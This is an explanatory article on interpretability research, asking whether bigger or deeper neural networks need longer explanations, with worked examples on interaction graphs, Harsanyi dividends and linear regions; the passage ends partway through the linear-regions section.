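# Does a larger or deeper neural network need a longer explanation?

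## Measuring the size of a network and the size of an explanation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. Training automatically adjusts them in small steps until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Because nobody writes the finished program, nobody knows at first how it works, and interpretability research tries to find out. Its explanations range from a list of the inputs that mattered for one decision to a step-by-step account of the whole computation. Whether a bigger network needs a longer explanation depends on how one measures the size of the network and the length of the explanation, and there are several ways to measure each.

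### Layers, units and parameters

The simplest networks consist of layers of units, also known as neurons. A unit multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The usual textbook choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

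Depth is the number of layers, width is the number of units in each layer, and the parameter count is the total number of weights and biases. These can change separately. A network with ten inputs, one hidden layer of 20 units and one output has 10×20 + 20 + 20 + 1 = 241 parameters. Adding a second hidden layer of 20 units brings the total to 661, while adding those 20 units to the existing layer brings it to 481. So "larger" and "deeper" mean different things, and evidence about one need not apply to the other.

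Without the ReLU, each layer would compute weighted sums of weighted sums, which are also weighted sums, so the 661-parameter network would reduce to a formula with ten weights and a bias. A parameter count therefore cannot by itself determine the length of an explanation.

Parameter counts have grown enormously. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) compares a 1989 digit-recognition network that had 9,760 parameters with language models that had passed 400 billion by 2024.

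Those language models are transformers, which can also move information between words. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. This list, called the residual stream, passes through every layer, and two kinds of component add to it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, so the numbers at a pronoun can come to reflect the name it stands for. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a small network of ordinary units that works on each position separately. Because both components only add to the stream, a researcher can often study one component's contribution on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

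### What makes an explanation long

Explanation size is the length of an extracted explanation in some stated unit, and each research tradition has its own unit. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and found 51 that measure size. The units follow the form of the explanation:

| Form of explanation | Usual unit of size |
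|---|---|
| Decision tree (a flowchart of tests) | depth, nodes or leaves |
| Rule set | rules, or conditions per rule |
| Graph | nodes and edges |
| List of influential inputs | inputs above a relevance threshold |
| Set of examples | number of examples |
| Text | words or sentences |
| Any of these, stored as a file | bytes |

A count of leaves can't be converted into a count of edges. Even within one row, researchers can report an absolute size or a relative one, which *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) distinguishes as size and sparsity. Suppose an explanation involves 200 of the 1,000 components in a small network, and 500 of the 10,000 in a large one. The large network's explanation is two and a half times as long, but it involves 5% of the components instead of 20%.

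Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of entities it posits, its description length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it. They warn that different measures can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose two methods describe a network's internal state by naming features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents. One method names 10 features from a dictionary of 1,000, and the other names 8 from a dictionary of a million. The second description is simpler by number of entities. But picking one entry out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits and picking one out of a million takes about 20, so the first description takes about 100 bits and the second about 160, which makes the first simpler by description length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure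 of simplicity for interpretability as an open question.

Bits are the closest thing to a common unit for measuring networks and explanations, though someone still has to decide how many bits to assign to each component. In a worked example, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) assigns 8 bits to each parameter and 16 to each box or wire in a diagram of the model. A full table of weights from 64 inputs to 4 outputs therefore takes 64×4×8 = 2,048 bits, before counting any boxes. The paper calls this encoding naive and treats the constants as less important than which of two descriptions is shorter.

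An explanation's size also means little without a measure of its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces what the network does on a stated set of inputs. For a spam filter that flags 5% of messages, "It never flags anything" is a very short explanation that agrees with the filter 95% of the time. A printout of every weight agrees all the time but is as long as the network. Every network has both a crude short explanation and a complete long one, so its explanation size is a curve of size against faithfulness. The explanation sizes of two networks are comparable only at the same level of faithfulness.

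*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) measures this trade-off by turning an explanation of a small model into a formal proof that the model's accuracy is at least some number. The brute-force proof is long and gives a tight guarantee. A proof that uses the explanation to skip steps is shorter but guarantees a lower accuracy, because the explanation ignores parts of the model that are small but not zero. Among proofs of the same length, more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

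The size of an explanation depends just as much on its scope and language. Suppose a network always reports correctly whether a string of ten bits contains an odd number of ones. A decision tree that reproduces it needs 1,024 leaves, one for every string, since flipping any bit flips the answer. That tree is a global explanation because it covers the whole network. The local explanation of a single answer is one path of ten tests through the tree. In English, the whole function can be described as "an odd number of ones". All three explanations are perfectly faithful, despite their different sizes.

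The tree would also be the same for a network of 200 parameters and one of 200 million, because it describes only which output goes with which input. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* identifies the same limitation in saliency maps, the heat maps that mark influential pixels, which give the same explanation for two models that implement the same function by different mechanisms. Explanations of the two mechanisms themselves may differ greatly in length.

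Much of the detailed work on language models explains their behavior on single examples. Most current methods for finding circuits (the parts of a network that suffice for a given task) trace the computation behind one generated token, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) similarly distinguish attribution graphs, which show why a model behaved as it did on one example, from a global analysis, which would cover the model more broadly. Even if such graphs were the same size for a small model and a large one, we would still not know how many different graphs each model needs.

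### Two opposite expectations

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that a model with more parts has more to explain, and measures complexity by parameter count. Too much information overwhelms the person receiving it, which limits how much an explanation can contain. Any explanation short of a complete list of parameters and activations (the numbers that units output on a given input) also leaves something out. So if the limit stays fixed as the network grows, the explanation must leave out more detail. Sarkar concludes that explainability is probably in a race with complexity and may never win it, but adds that this is less of a problem than it seems, because many useful models do low-stakes work that nobody needs explained.

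The doubtful step is from more parameters to more detail. An explanation of fixed length omits more parameters when the network is larger, but whether it omits more of what the network does depends on how many of the extra parameters are redundant. Sarkar's own essay gives reasons to think many of them might be. It cites the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. It also compares explanation to fluid dynamics, where the Navier–Stokes equations describe a flow while ignoring its particles, and are the same length for any volume of fluid.

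*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) raises a more technical version of the worry about transformers with more than 70 billion parameters. More layers and heads give components more ways to combine, and each output token depends on many heads at once. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, may also get worse, though this is a hypothesis. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports that across six models, the type of attention mechanism predicted the shape of circuits more reliably than parameter count did.

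The opposing view is that spare capacity lets a network find a simpler solution. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger's 2019 account of the thinking of Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, is an early statement of this view. In this account, very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. Stronger models have clearer concepts, at least until they pass human level and their concepts become alien. For example, it describes the image classifier InceptionV1 as more interpretable than the older AlexNet. InceptionV1 has far more layers than AlexNet but only about a tenth of the parameters, so the example supports a claim about better models, or perhaps deeper ones, not models with more parameters.

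Olah's picture may not apply to text either. In an exchange quoted in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubts that language models have the confusing middle stretch, because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, "completely unlike images".

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for the same view. It concerns flat solutions, which are settings of the weights that one can change slightly without hurting performance much. These solutions are typically simpler and more compressible. They fill a larger share of all possible settings as the parameter count rises, so training is more likely to find one, and measurements of trained networks do show fewer effective parameters in larger models. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) goes further and suggests that larger models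 "could be more interpretable" for a similar reason. That claim needs its own evidence, because a solution can be compressible in bits and still have no short description in terms a person would use.

### One extra unit

Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, offers a case small enough to check by hand. The task is to take two numbers between −1 and 1 and return their absolute values. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases. With three hidden units it has 2×3 + 3×2 = 12 weights. Fel trained networks of this kind on 100,000 random points, and the three-unit version only approximated the target, by a convoluted route. A fourth unit brings the total to 16 weights. (Fel's text calls this "one more parameter", but the addition is one unit with four weights.) The larger network fitted better and arrived at a form that anyone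 can read:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂)

For the input (0.5, −0.25), the four units output 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.25. The sums are 0.5 and 0.25, as they should be. For (−0.5, 0.25) the units output 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the sums are the same.

Three units are too few because a ReLU unit of this kind responds on only one side of zero, so each coordinate needs one unit for its positive values and another for its negative values. If the only unit for x₂ is ReLU(x₂), an x₂ value of −0.25 is output as 0. Training can reduce the average error by using the same units for both coordinates, but this makes the weights hard to interpret.

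Fel took the idea from Elhage and colleagues (2022), whose study in the Transformer Circuits Thread shows how inputs can share hidden units. When their network had six hidden units for three inputs, it learned exactly the clean form, with two units for each input. When it had 40 units for 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any moment, the inputs had to share units. In one pattern that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, a unit receives input A with weight 2 and input B with weight −½, and passes its result to output A with weight ½ and to output B with weight 2.

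- When B is −1 and A is 0, the unit outputs ½. Output B receives 1, which is right, and output A receives a stray ¼.
- When A is 1 and B is 0, the unit outputs 2. Output A receives 1, which is right, but output B receives 4 where it should have 0.

Another unit then pushes output B far below zero only in that situation, and a final ReLU clips the result to 0. A faithful explanation has to include the shared unit, the interference and this correction, none of which exist in a network with two units per input.

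The three-unit and four-unit networks in Fel's comparison compute different functions. A faithful explanation of the smaller network is longer because it has to reproduce that network's errors. The ranking also depends on the language used for the description. The smaller network has a shorter description as a list of weights, with 12 numbers against 16, but a longer one as a formula. Adding a fifth unit doesn't shorten the explanation further, because there is nothing left to simplify. Extra parameters can therefore shorten an explanation, but Fel presents the example as an intuition, not a proof, and it doesn't establish how often this happens in networks trained on real data.

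### Length, search and understanding

People discussing size and interpretability often conflate three questions: how long the explanation is, how hard it is to find, and how easily a person understands it. The answers can differ for the same network.

*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the length of an explanation from the effort needed to compute it. It explains a network's decisions through regions of the input space, which can be written in two ways. A list of linear inequalities grows with the number of units and the number of inputs. A list of corner points stays the same size as the number of inputs grows, according to the paper, but the effort of computing the corners from the inequalities rises exponentially with the number of inputs.

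Circuits raise a similar problem. Finding the best one takes so much computation that search algorithms typically return approximate answers, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that large models take much more time and resources to analyse, but this is evidence about how hard the search is, and the resulting explanation could still be short.

How easily a person can understand an explanation is a separate question from how long it is. *FunnyBirds* (2023), a set of artificial bird images for testing explanation methods, leaves compactness out of its automatic scores for this reason. A person can read a heat map over an image at a glance even though it takes up a lot of memory, and may fail to understand a complicated formula that takes up very little. Hubinger reports Olah's hope that people could understand a network translated into readable code,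 even though the code might be as long as the entire Linux kernel. Only experiments with human readers can directly test whether people understand an explanation.

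## Interaction graphs extracted from small networks and large language models

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has extracted the same kind of explanation from networks ranging from small multilayer perceptrons to language models with 14 billion parameters, and counted the parts of each explanation. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, which explains a network's output on one input by finding which combinations of input variables raised or lowered it. In "sit down and take it easy", for example, the words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and a network may respond to the three words together in a way it doesn't respond to any of them alone. The group calls such a joint contribution an interaction.

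### Building the graph for one input

The researcher first divides the input into n variables, such as words, image patches or columns of a table, and chooses one number v to explain. For a classifier, v is usually the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that class. The researcher then masks variables, replacing each with a neutral baseline value, such as its average over the dataset, to represent its absence. Each variable is either present or masked, so the input has 2ⁿ versions, and the researcher runs the network on all of them.

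The method then computes an effect w for every set S of variables:

w_S = Σ_{S′⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|S′|} v(x_{S′})

Here x_{S′} is the input with only the variables in S′ present, and |S| is the number of variables in S. This quantity is the Harsanyi dividend, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1963 to measure what a coalition of players earns beyond what its smaller coalitions earn. For two variables, it is the output with both present, minus the outputs with each present alone, plus the output with neither.

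Take v = 3x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with all three inputs equal to 1 and all baselines equal to 0:

| Variables present | v | Calculation | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 3 | 3 − 0 | 3 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | 3 | 3 − 3 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃ | 3 | 3 − 3 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| x₂, x₃ | 2 | 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 2 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 5 | 5 − 3 − 3 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 0 − 0 | 0 |

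Only two of the eight dividends are nonzero, and they match the two terms of the formula. The graph has a node for each input, a node for {x₁} with effect 3, a node for {x₂, x₃} with effect 2, and an output node that adds the effects. The predicted output for a masked input is the sum of the effects whose variables are all present. If only x₃ is masked, only the effect of {x₁} counts, and the prediction is 3.

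Dividends from real networks are rarely exactly zero, so the method prunes them. It repeatedly removes the interaction whose removal increases the squared error over all 2ⁿ versions the least. Ren, Li and colleagues then calculate a ratio by dividing the total strength of the remaining interactions by the sum of that strength and the part of the output those interactions don't explain. Keeping only {x₁} in the example leaves 2 of the 5 unexplained, so the ratio is 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. For most networks they tried, 10 to 100 interactions were enough to approximate the output.

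The last step merges combinations of variables that recur. Suppose three interactions each contain x₄, x₅, x₆ and one other variable. Drawn separately, they need twelve edges from the inputs. If a new node stands for x₄, x₅ and x₆ together, three edges lead into it and each interaction needs only two more, which makes nine. Merging can therefore reduce the number of edges while adding nodes. The method chooses new nodes by description length, which is the number of bits needed to list the nodes and write the interactions in terms of them. Nodes that occur in stronger interactions get shorter codes. The method repeatedly adds the shared combination that saves the most bits per variable, and stops when none saves any. The result is an And-Or graph.

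Like the decision tree for ten bits, the graph depends only on inputs and outputs, so a 2-layer and a 50-layer network that give the same outputs on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input have the same graph. Two networks that agree on ordinary inputs may still have different graphs, because they may respond differently to masked inputs, which can look unlike anything in the training data. Depth and parameter count can affect the graph only by changing which function the network learns. Circuits differ in this respect because they explain a network's internal parts.

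### Deeper networks on two small datasets

In an appendix, Ren, Li and colleagues tested whether deeper networks learn functions with larger graphs. They trained residual MLPs, which add each layer's input to its output, with different numbers of layers. They plotted the number of nodes in the graphs against the networks' depth and parameter count. They found that a more complex network did not necessarily have a more complex graph.

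One of their two datasets, Add-Mul, contains formulas that use only addition and multiplication, such as x₁ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆. In their other experiments with it, each formula had ten inputs that were 0 or 1, and between 10 and 100 terms. The correct graph is known in advance because every term whose variables all equal 1 is an interaction. Any network that learns the formula perfectly has that graph, whatever its depth. The experiment could therefore show whether extra layers add spurious interactions, but not whether deeper networks use their capacity to learn something more complicated, because the data contained only the formula.

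The other dataset, census records labelled by income, has no known formula, so it is a better test. But extra layers don't seem to improve predictions on it much, so it isn't surprising that they don't enlarge the explanation. Elsewhere in the paper, a two-layer MLP reached 79.9% accuracy, a five-layer MLP 79.0% and a five-layer residual MLP 80.5%, while an ensemble of decision trees reached 87.5%.

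The results also appear only in a figure, with no fitted trend. Adding layers increases both depth and parameter count, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It is a counterexample to the claim that a more complex network always has a larger graph, but it can't exclude a modest average effect.

### Different graphs from the same architecture

In other experiments in the same paper, the size of the graph changed even though the architecture stayed the same. In one, Ren, Li and colleagues trained two-layer, five-layer and residual five-layer MLPs with and without adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an algorithm has slightly altered to make it fail. They used three datasets: the census records, bike rentals, and television broadcasts labelled as commercials or not. Explaining the same share of the output took fewer interactions, nodes and edges for the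 adversarially trained networks.

The graphs may have shrunk because these networks learned less. On the census data, adversarial training lowered accuracy by one to four percentage points. But on the television data, both five-layer networks became slightly more accurate, and their graphs still shrank. Adversarial training also made the interactions more alike between networks with different random starting weights. For the residual networks on the census data, this similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.57, where 1 means identical.

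The number of interactions also depends on the baseline values, which aren't part of the network. In the worked example, suppose the baselines for x₂ and x₃ were ½ instead of 0. With everything masked, v is 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. Unmasking x₂ alone raises v to 1, so x₂ has an effect of ½ by itself. So does x₃, and the pair adds another ½. The function is the same, but the graph has four interactions instead of two. Ren, Li and colleagues used an optimizer to adjust the baselines within a narrow range around each variable's average, and found that this substantially reduced the number of interactions, nodes and edges needed to explain 70% of the effects. Counts from studies with different baselines are therefore not directly comparable.

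The interactions also change during training, even though the parameter count stays the same. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tracked image, text and 3D-object networks from random starting weights. They measured an interaction's complexity by its order, the number of variables it involves. At the start, medium-order interactions dominated. These faded in the first phase of training, leaving mostly interactions between a few variables. In the second phase the order rose again, starting at about the time the networks began to overfit, or do increasingly better on the training data than on new data.

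Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, found that the interactions that appear during overfitting are mostly of medium order. They saw the same pattern when they added non-generalizing features to a well-trained network. Both studies measured the strength of interactions at each order, not the size of a finished graph, but their results suggest that a small overfitted network could need a more complicated explanation than a large one that has learned only the general pattern.

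### From half a billion to 14 billion parameters

The broadest comparison of model sizes comes from Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They examined:

- four image classifiers, including ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers
- PointNet, which classifies 3D objects from points on their surface
- language models, including five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters

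Each explanation covered ten image patches, ten words or phrases, or nine regions of a 3D object. For the language models, v was the log-odds of the next token.

This version of the method also allows OR interactions, which contribute if at least one of their variables is present. In a film review, for example, either "boring" or "disappointing" may be enough to signal a negative opinion. Ten variables allow 2¹⁰ AND interactions and 2¹⁰ OR interactions, or 2,048 in all. The average number of interactions with a salient effect ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models. The 100 strongest interactions alone reproduced the outputs on all masked versions with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. This figure varied by about 0.002 between models. Zhang, Ren and Lou report that sparsity was relatively stable across model sizes, and conclude that it isn't a byproduct of size.

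The R² comparison is useful because it uses the same explanation size for every model, and the explanations are nearly equally faithful. But that size, 100 interactions, is more than the average number of salient interactions for any model in the study. If one model needed 20 interactions and another needed 60, 100 would be enough to explain both faithfully, so the test can't detect moderate differences in how many interactions the models need.

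The range of counts doesn't settle the question either, because its upper end is almost eight times its lower end and it combines results for language, images and 3D objects. The evidence for stability across sizes is a set of curves showing how quickly the interactions weaken from strongest to weakest, without a count for each model. The largest Qwen model has 28 times as many parameters as the smallest, so these curves are hard to reconcile with an explanation that grows in proportion to the parameter count, but they don't rule out a slow increase.

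An earlier study, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, does give counts for individual models. It used ten words from each of 1,000 sentences for the language models, and a table of television data for a five-layer MLP. It counted only AND interactions, of which there are 1,024:

| Model | Average salient interactions | Average theoretical upper bound |
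|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| Aquila-7B | 30.1 | 184.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Five-layer MLP | 54.4 | 229.1 |

These four models show no sign that more parameters mean more interactions. Aquila-7B has about five times as many parameters as OPT-1.3B but almost the same number of salient interactions, while the two 7-billion-parameter models differ by 20 interactions. The MLP has the most, even though an interaction had to reach 10% of the strongest one's effect to count as salient, compared with 5% for the language models. The MLP did a different task, so this doesn't mean that it is more complicated than a language model. The counts also vary a lot from input to input, with a standard deviation of 52 for OPT-1.3B.

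### A bound with no term for architecture

Zhang's group also has a mathematical explanation for why the counts are small. It starts from the average output when exactly k of the n variables are present. For ten words this gives eleven averages, from everything masked to nothing masked. Zhang, Ren and Lou require these averages to meet two criteria:

- **Monotonicity.** The average output rises as more variables are present. On average, more evidence should make the network more confident.
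- **Smoothness.** The gain from one more variable changes only gradually. Formally, if v̄(k) is the average with k variables present, then |v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| is at most C/n for some constant C.

In the worked example, the averages are 0, 1, 2.67 and 5. They rise at each step, and the gains (1, 1.67 and 2.33) change gradually.

The bound follows from a budget. If every salient interaction has a strength of at least ε, there can't be more of them than the total strength of all interactions divided by ε. The averages don't reveal that total directly, because positive and negative interactions partly cancel. They do constrain the net effect at each order. Let M be the smallest total of net effects that fits the averages, and η the fraction of the strength that survives cancellation. The bound on the number of salient interactions is then

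U = M/(ηε)

Suppose M is 1 and ε is 0.02, on a scale where the full output is about 1. Zhang, Ren and Lou measured an average η of 0.376 in language models. With these three values, the bound is about 133 interactions out of 2,048.

The bound has no term for architecture because it depends only on the network's outputs. There are n + 1 averages whether the network has two layers or is a transformer with 14 billion parameters. Ren, Gao and colleagues proved an earlier version under slightly different conditions, and attribute sparsity to the task. They argue that a well-trained network usually ends up with few interactions if the task requires sensible answers when part of the input is hidden.

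However, a bound without an architecture term can still differ between architectures, because smoothness and cancellation are properties of the trained network and might change with its size. The earlier proof has a similar quantity, an exponent describing how quickly confidence falls as variables are removed. Ren, Gao and colleagues measured values of about 0.9 to 1.5 in three language models, but say they can't guarantee in theory that it is small for every network. So size makes no difference to the bound if smoothness and cancellation stay the same, but whether they do in larger models is an empirical question.

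The bound is also loose. In the table above, it is between four and seven times the actual count, so the count could vary considerably and still stay below it.

Most inputs meet the monotonicity criterion. In the three language models, 84.5% to 89.9% of sentences met it. The sentences that didn't still had fairly few interactions, but more than those that did. In Aquila-7B, they averaged 66 interactions, compared with 30 for the sentences that met the criterion.

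The ten-bit parity function from the previous section, which reports whether the number of ones is odd, is one of the functions that violate the criteria completely. If the string is all ones and the baseline is 0, the averages jump between 0 and 1 as variables are added. The dividend of a single bit is 1, that of a pair is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, and that of a set of s bits has size 2^(s−1). All 1,023 non-empty sets therefore have a nonzero effect, and 386 of these effects exceed 5% of the largest in magnitude. Ren, Gao and colleagues list this task among their exceptions, along with networks whose output contains random noise and networks that respond to any one of a large number of image patches. They reply that parity isn't typical of classification and that a large OR can count as a single concept.

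### Which part of the result is empirical

With ten variables there are 1,024 outputs and 1,024 dividends, and each list can be calculated exactly from the other. The full set of dividends would therefore match a table of random numbers as well as it matches a network's outputs. Ren, Li and colleagues use the full set when they compare their explanation of a five-layer MLP with other methods on the census data. They report a squared error of less than 10⁻¹¹, which is only rounding, against 34.7 for the best alternative method. The discovery about neural networks is that a few of the dividends are enough to match the outputs closely.

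Researchers outside Zhang's group have found the same thing. *Learning to Understand* (2024) calls the same quantities Möbius coefficients and reports that, in three test cases, a small number of low-order ones gave an R² close to 1. *SPEX* (2025) uses different terminology but also finds that few terms are needed and that each involves few variables.

That language describes the output with XOR terms, which depend on whether an even or odd number of variables in a set are masked. The ten-bit parity function then needs only one XOR term and a constant, instead of 1,023 interactions. According to the conversion formula in *ProxySPEX* (2025), the Möbius coefficient of a set T is (−2)^|T| times the sum of the XOR coefficients of all sets that contain T. A single XOR term on ten variables therefore contributes to every AND interaction among them.

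Allowing OR interactions alongside AND interactions gives the same outputs many exact explanations. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three AND terms and "x₄ or x₅". It needs four terms with an OR interaction but six with AND interactions alone, because "x₄ or x₅" then becomes x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅.

In later studies, the group deals with this by searching for the explanation with the smallest total strength, which favors solutions with few terms. They also tolerate small errors, because noise would otherwise overwhelm the result. Chen and colleagues show that when the outputs have independent noise, the noise in the dividend of S has 2^|S| times the variance of the noise in a single output. For a set of ten variables, the variance is 1,024 times as large and the standard deviation 32 times. Zhang, Ren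 and Lou allow each output to be off by 2% of the average difference between the unmasked and fully masked outputs.

The counts therefore give the size of the shortest explanation that the search found at a certain level of faithfulness, not a neutral inventory of what is inside the network. A better search might find a shorter explanation. Zhang, Ren and Lou acknowledge that their procedure encourages sparsity, but point out that the results might still not have been sparse. Their reply is reasonable, because no search could compress 1,024 random numbers into a few dozen terms with so little error.

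The contents of an explanation are less dependable than its size. Chen and colleagues extracted the 100 strongest interactions of each type from the same BERT language model on the same sentence twice, changing only the starting values of the search. The results overlapped by 21%. To address this, they extracted explanations from several models at once and favored interactions that the models shared, which made the explanations slightly less sparse. Zhang, Ren and Lou say that interactions are one of several possible representations and aren't fully equivalent to the function that the network computes.

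### Ten variables at a time

The number of masked versions doubles with every added variable, so nearly all these experiments use about ten variables. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, ran each language model 1,024 times per prompt, then needed 30 to 60 seconds to fit the interactions. Twenty variables would take about a million runs. For longer prompts, the researchers choose ten meaningful words and leave the rest unmasked.

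This limits the graph to 2,048 interactions, however large the model is. The observed averages of 10 to 79 are too far below the limit for it to explain their similarity. The greater problem is that a graph of ten words in one sentence can't show how well a model combines information from distant parts of a long document, which may be the main reason a large model is better. A small and a large model may process those ten words in much the same way and still differ greatly on harder inputs.

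In reply to the objection about computation, Lou and colleagues say that a variable can be a phrase or a whole sentence, so ten variables can cover more than ten words. Faster algorithms also exploit sparsity. *Learning to Understand*, for example, describes one whose computation grows roughly as nK log n when only K interactions matter. Lou and colleagues add that a small set of meaningful words is often enough to study how interactions are distributed. These are good reasons to think that larger graphs are feasible, but they aren't evidence that the graphs of small and large models would remain similar in size. Lou and colleagues list among their study's limitations that it didn't include larger models, closed frontier models or long generated texts.

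### Interactions that several models share

Two models with graphs of similar size may still have different interactions. Lou and colleagues compared pairs of open language models, from BERT-large to Qwen2.5-14B, on the same prompts. They counted an interaction as shared if both models had it with the same sign. Only 2 to 22 interactions per prediction were shared, while 58 to 78 were not. The shared interactions were much stronger and mostly pushed the prediction score in the same direction, whereas the others tended to cancel out. Among the more advanced models, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction score.

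BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B had less in common. Falcon-7B has about as many parameters as several of the advanced models, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Better or more recent models seem to agree more.

Chen and colleagues suggest why this might happen. They found that two image classifiers with quite different architectures, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, relied on very similar interactions to recognize the digit 3. They propose that well-trained networks may converge on one set of interactions for each task. If so, a more capable model's explanation would differ from a weak model's but would not necessarily be longer.

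The evidence for convergence is preliminary. Lou and colleagues used only 20 prompts from each of two datasets and always explained a token to which both models assigned a high probability. This choice of token may exaggerate how much the models agree. Chen and colleagues extracted interactions from both networks at once, using their own method, which favors shared interactions. They found less sharing when they used a method that doesn't.

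### From one input to many

These graphs are local explanations, and they differ from input to input. Word order alone can change them substantially. In a small sentiment network, Ren, Li and colleagues found that the words "just", "not", "very" and "smart" had a joint effect of −0.7 in "it's just not very smart" and +3.6 in "it's not just very smart". The length of a global explanation therefore depends on how many different interactions appear across all inputs.

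Zhang, Ren and Lou took 50 photographs of faces with glasses, divided each into nine parts such as the nose, mouth and left eye, and extracted the interactions that a ResNet-50 used to detect the glasses. They did the same for PointNet with 100 motorbikes, each divided into nine parts. They then made a dictionary of the 100 most frequent interactions, which covered on average 83.0% of the salient interactions in a face and 68.7% of those in a motorbike.

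So a single dictionary can replace many separate graphs, at least when the inputs are alike. In each test, all the inputs belonged to one category, and people had labelled the parts so that a nose in one photograph corresponded to a nose in another. Ordinary text has no such fixed parts. With nine variables, there are only 1,024 possible interactions, and the dictionary contained about a tenth of them. Each test also used only one network, so neither shows whether a larger network needs a larger dictionary.

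Ren, Gao and colleagues argue more generally that interactions must recur from input to input, because otherwise a network would have to contain an enormous number of them. This assumes that a network can't contain that many, which is in doubt for a model with billions of parameters. Suppose a small and a large language model both use 50 interactions per sentence, but the small model draws them from a stock of 10,000 and the large one from 10 million. Their graphs would be the same size for every sentence, but the full list of interactions would be a thousand times longer for the large model.

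## Linear pieces, decision trees and logical formulas

An And-Or graph of ten variables has at most 2,048 interactions, however deep the network is. Other kinds of explanation have no such fixed limit. One is a list of linear pieces, which can double in length with each extra layer. As long as no ReLU unit switches between off (zero) and on (positive), the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A linear region is a part of the input space on which the network computes a single such function. A list of all the regions, with the formula for each, explains the network exactly.

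### Ten layers and 1,024 pieces

The standard example of rapid growth is the tent map, a function on the numbers from 0 to 1:

t(x) = 2x if x ≤ ½

t(x) = 2 − 2x if x > ½

Its graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how to build it out of ReLU units. For inputs between 0 and 1, two units are enough:

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

If x is 0.75, the units output 0.75 and 0.25, and the result is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is correct. The result is always between 0 and 1, so it can be the input to another copy of t. Applying t twice gives a function with four pieces:

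| Range of x | t(t(x)) |
|---|---|
| 0 to ¼ | 4x |
| ¼ to ½ | 2 − 4x |
| ½ to ¾ | 4x − 2 |
| ¾ to 1 | 4 − 4x |

The first copy of t works like folding a strip of paper in the middle and stretching it back to its full length. Whatever the second copy does to the folded strip happens twice on the original, so each further copy of t doubles the number of linear pieces. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) describe the layers of deep networks in general as folding their inputs like this in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*.

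A network that applies t a total of L times has L hidden layers of two units. The first layer has 4 parameters, each later layer has 6 and the output has 3, for a total of 6L + 1. A network with only one hidden layer needs at least one unit for every point where the graph bends, and there are 2^L − 1 of those:

| Times t is applied (L) | Parameters of the deep network | Linear pieces | Fewest units in a one-layer network |
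|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 61 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 121 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |

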